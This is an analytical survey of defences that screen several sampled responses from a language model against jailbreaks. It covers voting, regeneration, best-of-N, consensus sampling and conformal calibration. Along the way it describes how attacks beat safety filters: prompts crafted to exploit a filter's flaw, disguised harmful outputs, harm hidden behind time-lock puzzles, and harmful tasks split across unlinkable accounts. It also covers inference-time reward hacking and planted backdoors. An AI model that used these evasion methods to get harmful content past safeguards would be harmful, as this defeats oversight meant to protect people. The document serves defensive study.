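A safer version of the vote refuses when too many responses look harmful. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*. The system generates three to five responses to the unaltered prompt and classifies each as safe or harmful. It then picks a response that agrees with the majority, but refuses if there is a tie. If every response looks harmful, it sends a standard refusal. They estimate that this takes three to five times the computation of a single response, plus some for the classification.

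The researchers tested five defences on six small models, with 74 jailbreak prompts per model. With voting, about 13% to 15% of attacks succeeded on Qwen3 1.7B and DeepSeek-R1 1.5B. A single check of a single response did better, and no attack on DeepSeek-R1 1.5B got past it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the single check used a separate judge model chosen for its resistance to attack, while voting relied on the small model under attack. The better judge may explain the difference. The study also can't show how much voting helped, because the defended models faced harder prompts than the undefended ones.

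### Choosing between two answers

The defence in Lu, Yan and colleagues' *AutoJailbreak* (2024) generates two answers and has a judge choose between them. A model first decides whether the prompt looks malicious. If it does, the system rewrites the prompt in two ways. For a jailbreak in ordinary language, it summarises the prompt in one version and infers what the user really wants in the other. The main model answers both versions, a filter removes harmful answers, and another model picks the remaining answer that better addresses the question. If a model performs every step, the defence takes about nine calls for a suspicious prompt and two for an ordinary one.

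An automated attack succeeded 99% of the time on each of three undefended models. The defence cut that rate to 1.1% on Vicuna, 7.0% on Mistral and 12.6% on Qwen. On Vicuna, this was much better than either rewrite alone. On the other two models, just summarising the prompt worked better, cutting the attack's success rate to 3.1% on Mistral and 7.3% on Qwen.

A second answer may have made things worse for those models because the judge rewards helpfulness. As in the address example, the most helpful answer may be a harmful one that the filter missed, while the safest would be a refusal. Lu and colleagues didn't measure the judge's effect separately, so this explanation is a guess. Their method of scoring attacks also raises doubts, since it recognised only 65% of successful jailbreaks in one test.

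### Trying again after a block

The simplest way to use extra responses is to generate another whenever the filter blocks one. This helps honest users, who get an answer instead of an error message, but its effect on an attack is very different.

Suppose an adversarial prompt makes 95% of responses harmful. The filter misses 2% of harmful responses and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones, and all errors are independent. Each try then has three possible results:

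- The filter passes a harmful response: 0.95 × 0.02 = 1.9%.
- The filter passes a harmless response: 0.05 × 0.99 = 4.95%.
- The filter blocks the response: the remaining 93.15%.

If the system stops after one try, it releases harm 1.9% of the time. If it may try again, it reaches the second try 93.15% of the time, the third 0.9315² of the time, and so on. Over five tries, the chance of releasing harm is

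0.019 × (1 + 0.9315 + 0.9315² + 0.9315³ + 0.9315⁴) = 8.3%.

With no limit on tries, the system always releases a response eventually, after 14.6 tries on average. The chance that this response is harmful is the harmful share of the responses that pass, 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.0495), or 27.7%.

The filter is equally accurate on every try, but the risk grows with the number of tries. Each time the filter blocks a response, usually a harmful one correctly caught, the system generates another, until the filter misses a harmful response or a rare harmless one appears. The harmful share of released responses is 27.7% however many tries the system makes, but more tries make a release more likely.

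A block is also evidence about the prompt. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is this attack and the rest produce only harmless responses. After one block, the chance that the prompt is the attack rises from 0.1% to 8.5%, and after two blocks to about 90%. The second figure is too high if false alarms cluster on particular prompts, as they tend to. A system can act on this evidence by stopping after the first block instead of regenerating until a response passes.

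A system can refuse fewer honest users by using the same evidence in a vote. Under the last two rules in the table, if enough responses pass, the system releases one of those at random. The last column is for prompts that produce only harmless responses.

| Rule | Harmful response released | Harmless response released | Refusal | Honest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 1.9% | 4.95% | 93.15% | 1% |
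| Up to five tries | 8.3% | 21.6% | 70.1% | Almost none |
| Unlimited tries | 27.7% | 72.3% | None | None |
| Two responses, both must pass | 0.13% | 0.34% | 99.5% | 2% |
| Five responses, at least three must pass | 0.08% | 0.21% | 99.7% | 0.001% |

With the same model and the same filter, five responses can therefore raise the risk to 8.3% or lower it to 0.08%. The vote's disadvantage is that it also takes five model calls to answer each honest user's question, whereas regeneration takes barely more than one.

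A quick first check could reduce the number of extra responses needed. *VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) defends models that describe images against tiny image changes that cause wrong descriptions. It makes ten altered versions of each image and measures how much the model's internal representation changes. It sets the threshold for this change so that about 95% of unattacked images pass and need only one response. Images that fail get 11 responses, which another model merges, keeping the details on which they agree. An unattacked image therefore needs about 1.5 responses on average. Merging makes sense for factual errors but would be risky for harmful content, because it could combine pieces from several drafts into one answer.

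Resampling has the same limit in other fields. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied systems that generate computer programs until one passes a set of tests. Some wrong programs pass, and more attempts don't make a wrong program less likely to pass, so accuracy has a ceiling however much computation the system uses. Weaker models produced more of these false passes. Similarly, an adversarial prompt increases the proportion of harmful responses among those a safety filter releases. If 10% of the generated responses are harmful, 0.2% of those released by the filter in the example are harmful, but if 99% are harmful, the figure rises to 67%.

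### Regenerating until enough checkers approve

A proof about a similar method seems to contradict the 27.7% result. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol have n checkers vote on each response. The system releases the response if at least k approve and otherwise generates a new one, with no limit on the number of tries. Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate, the share of released responses that are bad, can fall exponentially as cost rises.

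Let b be the share of generated responses that are bad, and let P_bad and P_good be the chances that a bad or good response gets at least k approvals. The failure rate is

b·P_bad / (b·P_bad + (1 − b)·P_good).

With one checker, this is the calculation that gave 27.7%. If c is the cost of one check relative to one response, the average cost of a released response is

(1 + nc) / (b·P_bad + (1 − b)·P_good),

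measured in single responses. The top line is the cost of one try, and the bottom line is the chance that a try ends in a release.

Watts and Sokol tested the method on two tasks, using six checkers and continuing until the system had released 1,000 responses. In the first task, a user wrongly disputed the answer to a maths problem, and GPT-4o-mini then answered wrongly in 62 of 100 preliminary trials. In the second, a prompt tricked GPT-3.5 into revealing a passcode in 11 of 50.

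| | Maths problem | Passcode |
|---|---|---|
| Bad responses without checkers | 62% | 22% |
| Responses generated | 2,405 | 1,137 |
| Bad responses among the 1,000 released | 156 (15.6%) | 32 (3.2%) |
| Bad releases per response generated | 6.5% | 2.8% |
| Cost per released response | 6.6 times | About 10.8 times |

The checkers clearly helped on both tasks. The fourth row estimates how often the system would have released a bad response if it had stopped after one try. For the maths problem, regeneration raised that rate from 6.5% to 15.6%, but it also raised the rate of correct answers from 35% to 84%. That is probably a good trade for homework and a bad one for instructions for a crime. (Watts and Sokol give the threshold as four approvals out of six, but their predicted failure rates match the formula only for three, so the experiment probably used three.)

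### When both results hold

The proof assumes that every possible response has a fixed chance of approval, that the checkers vote independently, and that the response with the highest chance of approval is safe and has no ties. The system sets the required share of approvals, k/n, just below that highest chance. As n grows, each response's share of approvals approaches its chance of approval, so the top response keeps passing and the chance that any other response passes shrinks exponentially. The amount of checking per try grows only in proportion to n.

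These assumptions allow individual checkers to be quite inaccurate. In the maths task, the checkers approved 21% of wrong answers and only 73% of correct ones. But the assumptions don't allow any harmful response to be as convincing to the checkers as the best safe one.

The 27.7% calculation and the proof are both correct. The calculation assumes one filter and increases the number of tries, whereas the proof assumes unlimited tries and increases the number of checkers. The next table applies both to the same adversarial prompt, with 95% of responses harmful and unlimited tries. Every checker misses 2% of harmful responses and wrongly rejects 1% of safe ones, and all of them must approve a response. In the middle column, the checkers make mistakes independently. In the last column, they all miss the same 2% of harmful responses.

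| Checkers | Failure rate, independent misses | Failure rate, shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.7% | 27.7% |
| 2 | 0.77% | 27.9% |
| 3 | 0.016% | 28.1% |

If checkers miss harmful answers independently, a system with two checkers and unlimited regeneration releases harm 0.77% of the time, compared with 1.9% for a system with one checker and one try. But for any given number of checkers, stopping after one try is safer than regenerating. With two checkers, it reduces the risk to 0.038%.

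If all the checkers miss the same harmful responses, adding more checkers doesn't help, because those responses still get every vote and the proof's main assumption fails. This is a serious problem for identical checkers, and in the earlier tests of output guards, even different guards tended to miss the same responses.

The proof also gives little indication of how many responses the system must generate. If the system releases only the most-approved response, and the model writes that response once in a million tries, each release takes a million tries on average. A practical system would use a lower threshold that admits many safe responses, but the threshold must still exceed the approval rate of the most convincing harmful response.

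From 50 sampled responses, Watts and Sokol estimate that about 160 times the normal cost would reduce passcode leaks to one in a trillion. But if 1% of responses leaked the passcode in a way that always fooled the checkers, a sample of 50 would contain none of them 60% of the time. The failure rate could then never fall below about 1%, even if the estimate were far lower. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that nobody can guarantee their assumption when the number of possible responses is so large, and they recommend new tests for each high-stakes use.

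### Why the best score can be the wrong choice

A system can generate N drafts and release the one the filter scores as safest, instead of stopping at the first that passes. AI developers use the same method, called *best-of-N*, to improve answer quality. They score the drafts with a *reward model*, which predicts how highly people would rate each answer.

Suppose a filter gives every draft a safety score from 0 to 1. For some prompt, 69.9% of drafts are harmless and score about 0.9, and 30% are harmful and score about 0.3. The remaining 0.1% are harmful but happen to exploit a flaw in the filter, and score 0.99. The system releases something harmful if any draft exploits the flaw, or if all the drafts are of the ordinary harmful kind. The chance is

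1 − 0.999^N + 0.3^N.

| Drafts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of releasing harm | 30.1% | 9.2% | 3.0% | 0.67% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

At first, extra drafts help because the system is likely to choose a harmless one over the ordinary harmful ones. Beyond six, extra drafts increase the risk, because the system always chooses a draft that exploits the flaw and is more likely to find one as it compares more drafts. A filter can judge 99.9% of drafts correctly and still usually choose a harmful one from 1,000.

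Researchers have found the same pattern with reward models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes it as common for performance to rise and then fall as N increases. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the hacking threshold and compares the pattern to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. True quality can also keep improving, get worse from the start, or get worse and then improve, depending on how the score's errors relate to true quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) likewise warns only that a larger N may increase the risk of a decline. In Stroebl and colleagues' programming tests, the best number of attempts was often below ten once wrong programs carried a penalty.

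One remedy, *soft best-of-N*, picks a draft at random but gives higher-scoring drafts better odds. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, choosing among 75 candidate actions in 60 cases. The method helped only modestly, and no single setting worked best for both safety and task success. *From Curiosity to Caution* proposes pessimism, which means trusting a high score less when it may be unreliable.

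With a safety filter, soft selection sometimes picks a draft that the filter has correctly scored as harmful. A better rule may be to remove every draft that scores below a threshold and choose at random among the rest. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 would keep the risk at or below 0.14% for any number of drafts, because a draft that exploits the flaw would have no advantage over a harmless one. The system could no longer pick the best answer, though it could still use a separate measure of quality to rank the drafts that passed. That ranking would bring back the problem seen with helpfulness judges if harmful drafts also tended to look more helpful.

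In these examples, drafts exploit the flaw by accident. An attacker who knows the filter can write a prompt that makes drafts much more likely to exploit it, for instance by asking for wording that the filter associates with safe answers. If 10% of drafts exploit the flaw, a system that chooses the best of ten drafts will release a harmful one 65% of the time.

### When every response is unsafe

Extra responses are most useful when harmful ones are occasional accidents. If a prompt produces a harmful response 10% of the time, independently on each run, a vote among five responses using an accurate checker will nearly always find that most are safe. But failures tend to cluster on particular prompts, as the beta-binomial model describes, and a successful jailbreak can make nearly every response harmful. In that case, generating more responses can't produce a safe answer, and the system has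 to refuse.

With the same 2% miss rate and a prompt that makes every response harmful, a system that tries once releases a harmful response 2% of the time, and one that tries up to five times does so 9.6% of the time. With unlimited tries, the system always releases a harmful response eventually, after 50 tries on average. A second independent checker raises that average to 2,500 tries, but a harmful response is still always released. The exponential proof doesn't apply because there is no safe response for the checkers to pass instead. The system therefore needs a limit on the number of tries.

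Requiring three of five responses to pass reduces the risk to 0.008%, but only if the filter's misses are random. Suppose the prompt also makes the model disguise its answers, so that the filter misses 90% of them. A single response then releases harm 90% of the time, and the three-of-five vote does so 99% of the time. Generating more responses with the same model and checking them with the same filter can't correct an error that recurs each time. The system needs a source of information with different errors, such as a check on the prompt or a different model. *Consensus sampling* takes the second approach by comparing several models and declining to answer when they don't agree enough.

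## What can be guaranteed about screening a set of responses?

A measured error rate applies only to the attacks that researchers tried, while a proof can also cover attacks that nobody has thought of, as long as its assumptions hold. Most of the relevant proofs concern a single response or a series of requests, so applying them to a response set takes an extra step.

### Harm that no practical filter can recognise

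Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, prove that some filters must fail. Their proofs use a *time-lock puzzle*, which is quick to create but takes a fixed, very large number of steps to solve. In the standard version, the solver repeatedly squares a number, keeping only the remainder after dividing each result by a second number, n.

Suppose the starting number is 2, n is 77 and the puzzle requires ten squarings. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the solution is 16. The puzzle's creator knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024. Dividing 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 60, leaves a remainder of 4, and 2 to the power 4 is also 16. When n has hundreds of digits, nobody knows a fast way to find its factors or skip the squarings. Extra computers don't help, because each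 step needs the result of the one before.

Ball and colleagues first use such puzzles to hide a harmful request in a prompt. A language model uses random numbers to choose its words, and a locked request looks like random numbers. Replacing the random numbers with the locked request produces a prompt that reads like any other. The model in the proof recovers the numbers from the prompt, solves the puzzle and answers the request. A prompt filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can do little better than guess. A filter with as much computing power as the model could solve it too, but in practice filters are usually much smaller than the models they protect.

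The model in this proof answers the hidden request openly, so a filter that reads the response could still catch the harm. A second theorem covers output filters. In this case, the model hides the harm in its response behind a puzzle that takes far longer to solve than the model or the filter can run, and someone outside the system eventually solves it. No efficient filter can distinguish these responses from harmless ones, even if it runs for longer than the model. The theorem applies only when harm is hard to recognise from the text, so it doesn't rule out a reliable check for something simple, such as a customer's address.

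Ball and colleagues' result covers filters that read one response at a time, but a standard technique from cryptography, the *hybrid argument*, extends it to joint screeners, which read several responses together. A filter's *advantage* is the difference between how often it blocks harmful responses and how often it blocks harmless ones. Suppose a joint screener reads ten harmless responses, which are then replaced with harmful ones, one at a time. If any replacement noticeably changed how often the screener blocked the set, a filter could judge a single response by generating the other nine itself and running the screener on all ten. So if no efficient filter has an advantage above one in a billion on one response, no efficient joint screener has an advantage above ten in a billion on ten.

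This assumes that the model creates a new puzzle for every response. If it reused part of a puzzle, a joint screener might detect the repetition, but a single-response filter could not.

The theorems concern models built for the proofs, and nobody has shown that a commercial model behaves this way. Ball and colleagues reply that an outside filter has to work on any model, since its operator can't inspect the model's internals. The proofs don't cover filters that can read those internals, such as Anthropic's linear probe.

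Their experiments provide less evidence about the theorems. Of 1,097 jailbreak prompts, Llama Guard 2 let through 34% and ShieldGemma 79%. When the researchers disguised the prompts with simple codes, Llama Guard 2 let through between 66% and 88%, depending on the code. But the conversations the guards checked also contained the decoded prompts, so a lack of computing power can't explain the misses.

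### Releasing only what several models could have written

Even when harm is invisible in the text, other models can provide evidence about it. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, describe a system with k models, at least s of which it assumes to be safe, without knowing which ones. It runs for up to R rounds:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw a response from it.
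2. Calculate the probability that each model would produce exactly this response.
3. Release the response with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k.
4. If the response isn't released, start another round. After R rounds, decline to answer.

In an invented example, models A and B are safe, C is not, and only three responses are possible. The number of models assumed to be safe, s, is 2.

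| Response | A | B | C | Chance of drawing it | Chance of release once drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless 1 | 60% | 40% | 5% | 35.0% | 64% |
| Harmless 2 | 39.9% | 59.9% | 5% | 34.9% | 64% |
| Harmful | 0.1% | 0.1% | 90% | 30.1% | 0.33% |

The system draws the harmful response 30% of the time but releases it only once in every 300 times it is drawn, because two of the three models would almost never write it. One round therefore has a 0.1% chance of releasing the harmful response.

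The proof follows from multiplying the last two columns. The chance of drawing a response is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying it by the chance of release leaves the average of the s smallest, which can't be more than the average for the s safe models, whatever the other models do. Adding this up over all harmful responses and R rounds gives

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models).

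With R rounds, the system declines to answer with probability (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the chance that one round releases a response. In the example Z is 45%, so the system declines 55% of the time with one round, 5% with five and 0.25% with ten. The actual risk is 0.21% with five rounds and 0.22% with ten, well below the respective limits of 0.5% and 1%.

Z depends on the *overlap* between the safe models. For two models, this is the smaller of their two probabilities for each response, added up over all responses. A and B overlap by 80%. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, two of three models are safe and overlap by only 20%, which guarantees a Z of at least 10%. Bringing the chance of declining below 1% could then take 44 rounds, and the risk limit would be 44 times the safe models' average.

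The main practical obstacle is too little overlap between the models' responses. Two good models can give the same advice in different words, and the chance that one would write the other's exact text may be tiny for a long response. The method works much better for yes-or-no answers and chemical formulas. It also requires each model's probabilities, which an interface that returns only text doesn't provide.

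Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on images from three sources, one of which hid a 20-digit card number in each picture. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none for 30 prompts, and the share of prompts it declined fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. But with only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%. The two safe sources were also the same model, so they overlapped completely.

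The guarantee covers one answer, and risk accumulates over repeated use. If the safe models' average risk is one in a million and R is 10, each answer has a risk of at most one in 100,000. Over 1,000 answers, the total risk is at most 1%. Information hidden in the answers also accumulates. In effect, the unsafe models either choose one of R candidates from the safe models or decline, so each answer can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits. With four rounds, that is 2.3 bits. The card number takes 67 bits, so after 29 answers the limit no longer rules out a full leak.

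The simplest approach for a set of k responses is to run the method k times. This multiplies by k the limit on the risk that at least one response is harmful, but it doesn't limit the harm the responses could cause in combination. A system could instead treat the whole list as one output and compare how likely each model was to write it. The proof works for any definition of harmful output, including lists whose responses are harmful only in combination. But the models would then have to agree on every response in the list, so the overlap would be even smaller.

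The method would work against the disguised responses in Ball and colleagues' second theorem if enough other models were safe, because those models would almost never produce such a response by chance. Ordinary jailbreaks are harder to defend against, since one prompt can fool many models. If it makes all of them answer harmfully, they agree on harmful responses and the guarantee gives no protection. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to be more useful against a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that someone has planted in one model.

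### Setting a threshold from past prompts

Calibration can guarantee an average error rate without requiring safe models or an accurate filter. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) choose a threshold using examples with known outcomes. For response sets, each example would be one prompt with all its responses. A person or model would label what the system releases at each threshold as harmful or harmless, and the label can take into account harm from the responses combined.

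Suppose an operator wants to release a harmful set for at most 1% of prompts and has 999 labelled examples. The method chooses the least strict threshold for which

(harmful sets released + 1) / (999 + 1) ≤ 1%,

so it allows at most nine. The extra 1 treats the next prompt as a failure in advance. If that prompt comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, and no more than ten of them can lead to harm. The calculation doesn't require the responses within a set to be independent, because each set counts as one example. With fewer than 99 examples, no threshold can meet the 1% limit, so the system has to use its strictest setting, such as blocking everything.

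The proof also requires that a stricter threshold never releases more harm. This holds if the system blocks whole sets or removes responses, since removing text gives the user nothing new. The requirement can fail if the system returns the most helpful response that passes. Suppose the most helpful response is harmless but has a harm score of 0.40, while a harmful one scores 0.30. If the system blocks at 0.50, both pass and it returns the harmless response. Tightening the threshold to 0.35 blocks that response, so the system returns the harmful one instead. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when the requirement fails, the actual risk can exceed the target by almost any amount.

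One way to restore the guarantee is to count an example as a failure at a given threshold if that threshold or any stricter one would release harm. This can make the system block far more than necessary. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this method with correcting only the average over all examples, which gives a lower estimate of risk. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that a similar guarantee holds when the choice of threshold is stable, meaning that leaving out one example changes it little.

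Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, calibrate sets of responses directly. Their system draws up to 20 responses, rejects those that are poor or too similar to earlier ones, and stops when the set probably contains an acceptable one. If each response had an independent 30% chance of being acceptable, nine would give at least a 95% chance of including an acceptable one. This calculation uses the any-response formula, with an acceptable response as the event.

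Guaranteeing that a set contains at least one acceptable response doesn't make the set safe, because a set with one acceptable response and 19 harmful ones would meet the guarantee. Quach and colleagues also have a version that selects individual sentences and limits the chance that any selected sentence is wrong. Replacing "wrong" with "harmful" would limit the risk that any response is harmful, but judging sentences separately would still miss harm that arises only when they are combined.

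All these limits are averages. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains for conformal risk control, the average covers both the random choice of calibration examples and the new case. A system could meet a 1% limit by failing every time on 1% of prompts, and an attacker would look for those prompts. It could also meet the limit by blocking 99% of sets and releasing harmful responses in all the rest. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) addresses the second problem with a guarantee for the responses the system accepts. However, its proof assumes that the system's probability estimates are correct, and an adversarial prompt could well make them wrong.

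The harder problem is that the limit assumes new prompts are drawn at random from the calibration source, and an attacker's prompts are not. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that real data may violate this assumption even without an attacker. If the calibration examples are independent draws from one source, the risk on a new source is at most the old limit plus the *total variation distance* between the two sources. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. A distance of 2% raises a 1% limit to 3%. If an attacker always sends one new prompt that ordinary users never write, the distance is 100%, so the limit no longer guarantees anything.

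The average over all traffic may still look fine. If one request in 1,000 is an attack and every attack succeeds, the overall limit rises only from 1% to about 1.1%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues can extend the guarantee to attackers who choose from a fixed class of changes to ordinary inputs. To do this, the operator labels each example with the worst result that any change in the class produces. If the class contained 500 ways of rewording a question, the guarantee would cover an attacker who picked the best of them for a typical question, but not an attacker who invented a new one.

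### When a service can't tell who receives the answers

Screening faces a different limit when an attacker collects the pieces of a harmful task through several accounts. The central proof of *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* compares two cases in which three accounts each request one piece. In the first, one person controls all three accounts and combines the answers. In the second, the accounts belong to three strangers who never meet. The service has identical records in both cases, so any monitor must make the same decisions in both. If it releases all three pieces, the attack succeeds in the first case and nothing bad happens in the second.

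A better model can't solve this, because the records don't contain the missing fact. Generating extra responses doesn't help either, and neither does anything else the service computes from the requests, because the results would be the same in both worlds.

The defender can still block some requests at random, at a cost to honest users. Suppose a task needs three pieces, which honest users also request 10, 20 and 30 times. If nothing distinguishes the attacker's requests, the cheapest way to stop the attack is to block every request for the first piece, which costs ten honest requests. Doing this half the time costs five on average and stops half the attacks. In general, the lowest possible attack success rate with one attempt per piece is

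1 − B/D,

or zero if B is larger than D. B is the average number of honest requests blocked, and D is the number of honest requests for the least requested piece of each task, added up over all tasks.

The experiments used 91 programming tasks that models refuse when asked directly, and 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces of code. D was 1,998, or 17.5% of the honest requests. If an ideal defender blocked no more than 1% of honest requests, the attacker would therefore still succeed at least 94% of the time. With up to five attempts at each piece, this rises to about 99%. Blocked honest users also try again, so blocking a request on every attempt uses up more of the 1%.

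If honest users have long-standing accounts and attackers use new ones, blocking the first request from each new account could stop every one-attempt attack while refusing about 0.8% of honest requests. Retries remove this advantage too. Under a 1% limit, the attacker succeeds 37% of the time with two attempts per piece and 92% with 16.

Real defences did worse than the ideal one. The researchers allowed them to block at most 1% of the matching honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. In the main test, the best defence within both limits let 97.6% of attacks succeed on the first attempt. In a control test meant to show that a defence could succeed, two defences cut the first-attempt success rate to about 9% and zero, but one retry raised both rates to about 99%.

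Refusals also helped the attacker, a problem similar to the one simultable auditing addresses in databases. Across many simulated settings, an attacker who learned only from which requests passed typically succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who never adjusted. Blocks gave the service no comparable information, because they didn't show whether the blocked user was an attacker or an honest user.

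These tests used artificial tasks and mostly machine-written requests, since there are no public data on who combines answers in real life. The honest requests also began with a shared introduction that the attack requests lacked. Several filters seemed to detect attacks almost perfectly, but did little better than chance once the researchers removed that introduction. The results also depend on how common honest requests are. On unfamiliar tasks with only one honest request for each attack request, attacks on the best defence succeeded 40% of the time on the first attempt and 84% of the time within five attempts.

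The two-worlds argument does not apply when a response set goes to one known user, because the service can link every response to the same person. It also does not apply when the user regenerates an answer from the same account, provided the service keeps a record of what it has released.

Even when the recipient is known, a screener must still recognise when a set completes a harmful task. When researchers asked a 35-billion-parameter model to judge this for small groups of requests, its AUC was 0.758. To catch every group that completed a harmful task, it had to wrongly flag 48.3% of the others. This is a weakness of the judge, and a better model could reduce it.

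Retries from a new account bring back the two-worlds problem. The service can recognise an exact repeat of a question, but it can't tell whether the same person or a stranger is asking. This also makes Glukhov and colleagues' leakage limit of kε + D hard to apply, because the service doesn't know how many interactions to count towards k. To do better, the service needs something beyond its records of requests. It could verify identities, which reduces honest users' privacy, or use payments and rate limits, which can make new accounts harder to obtain but also restrict honest users.
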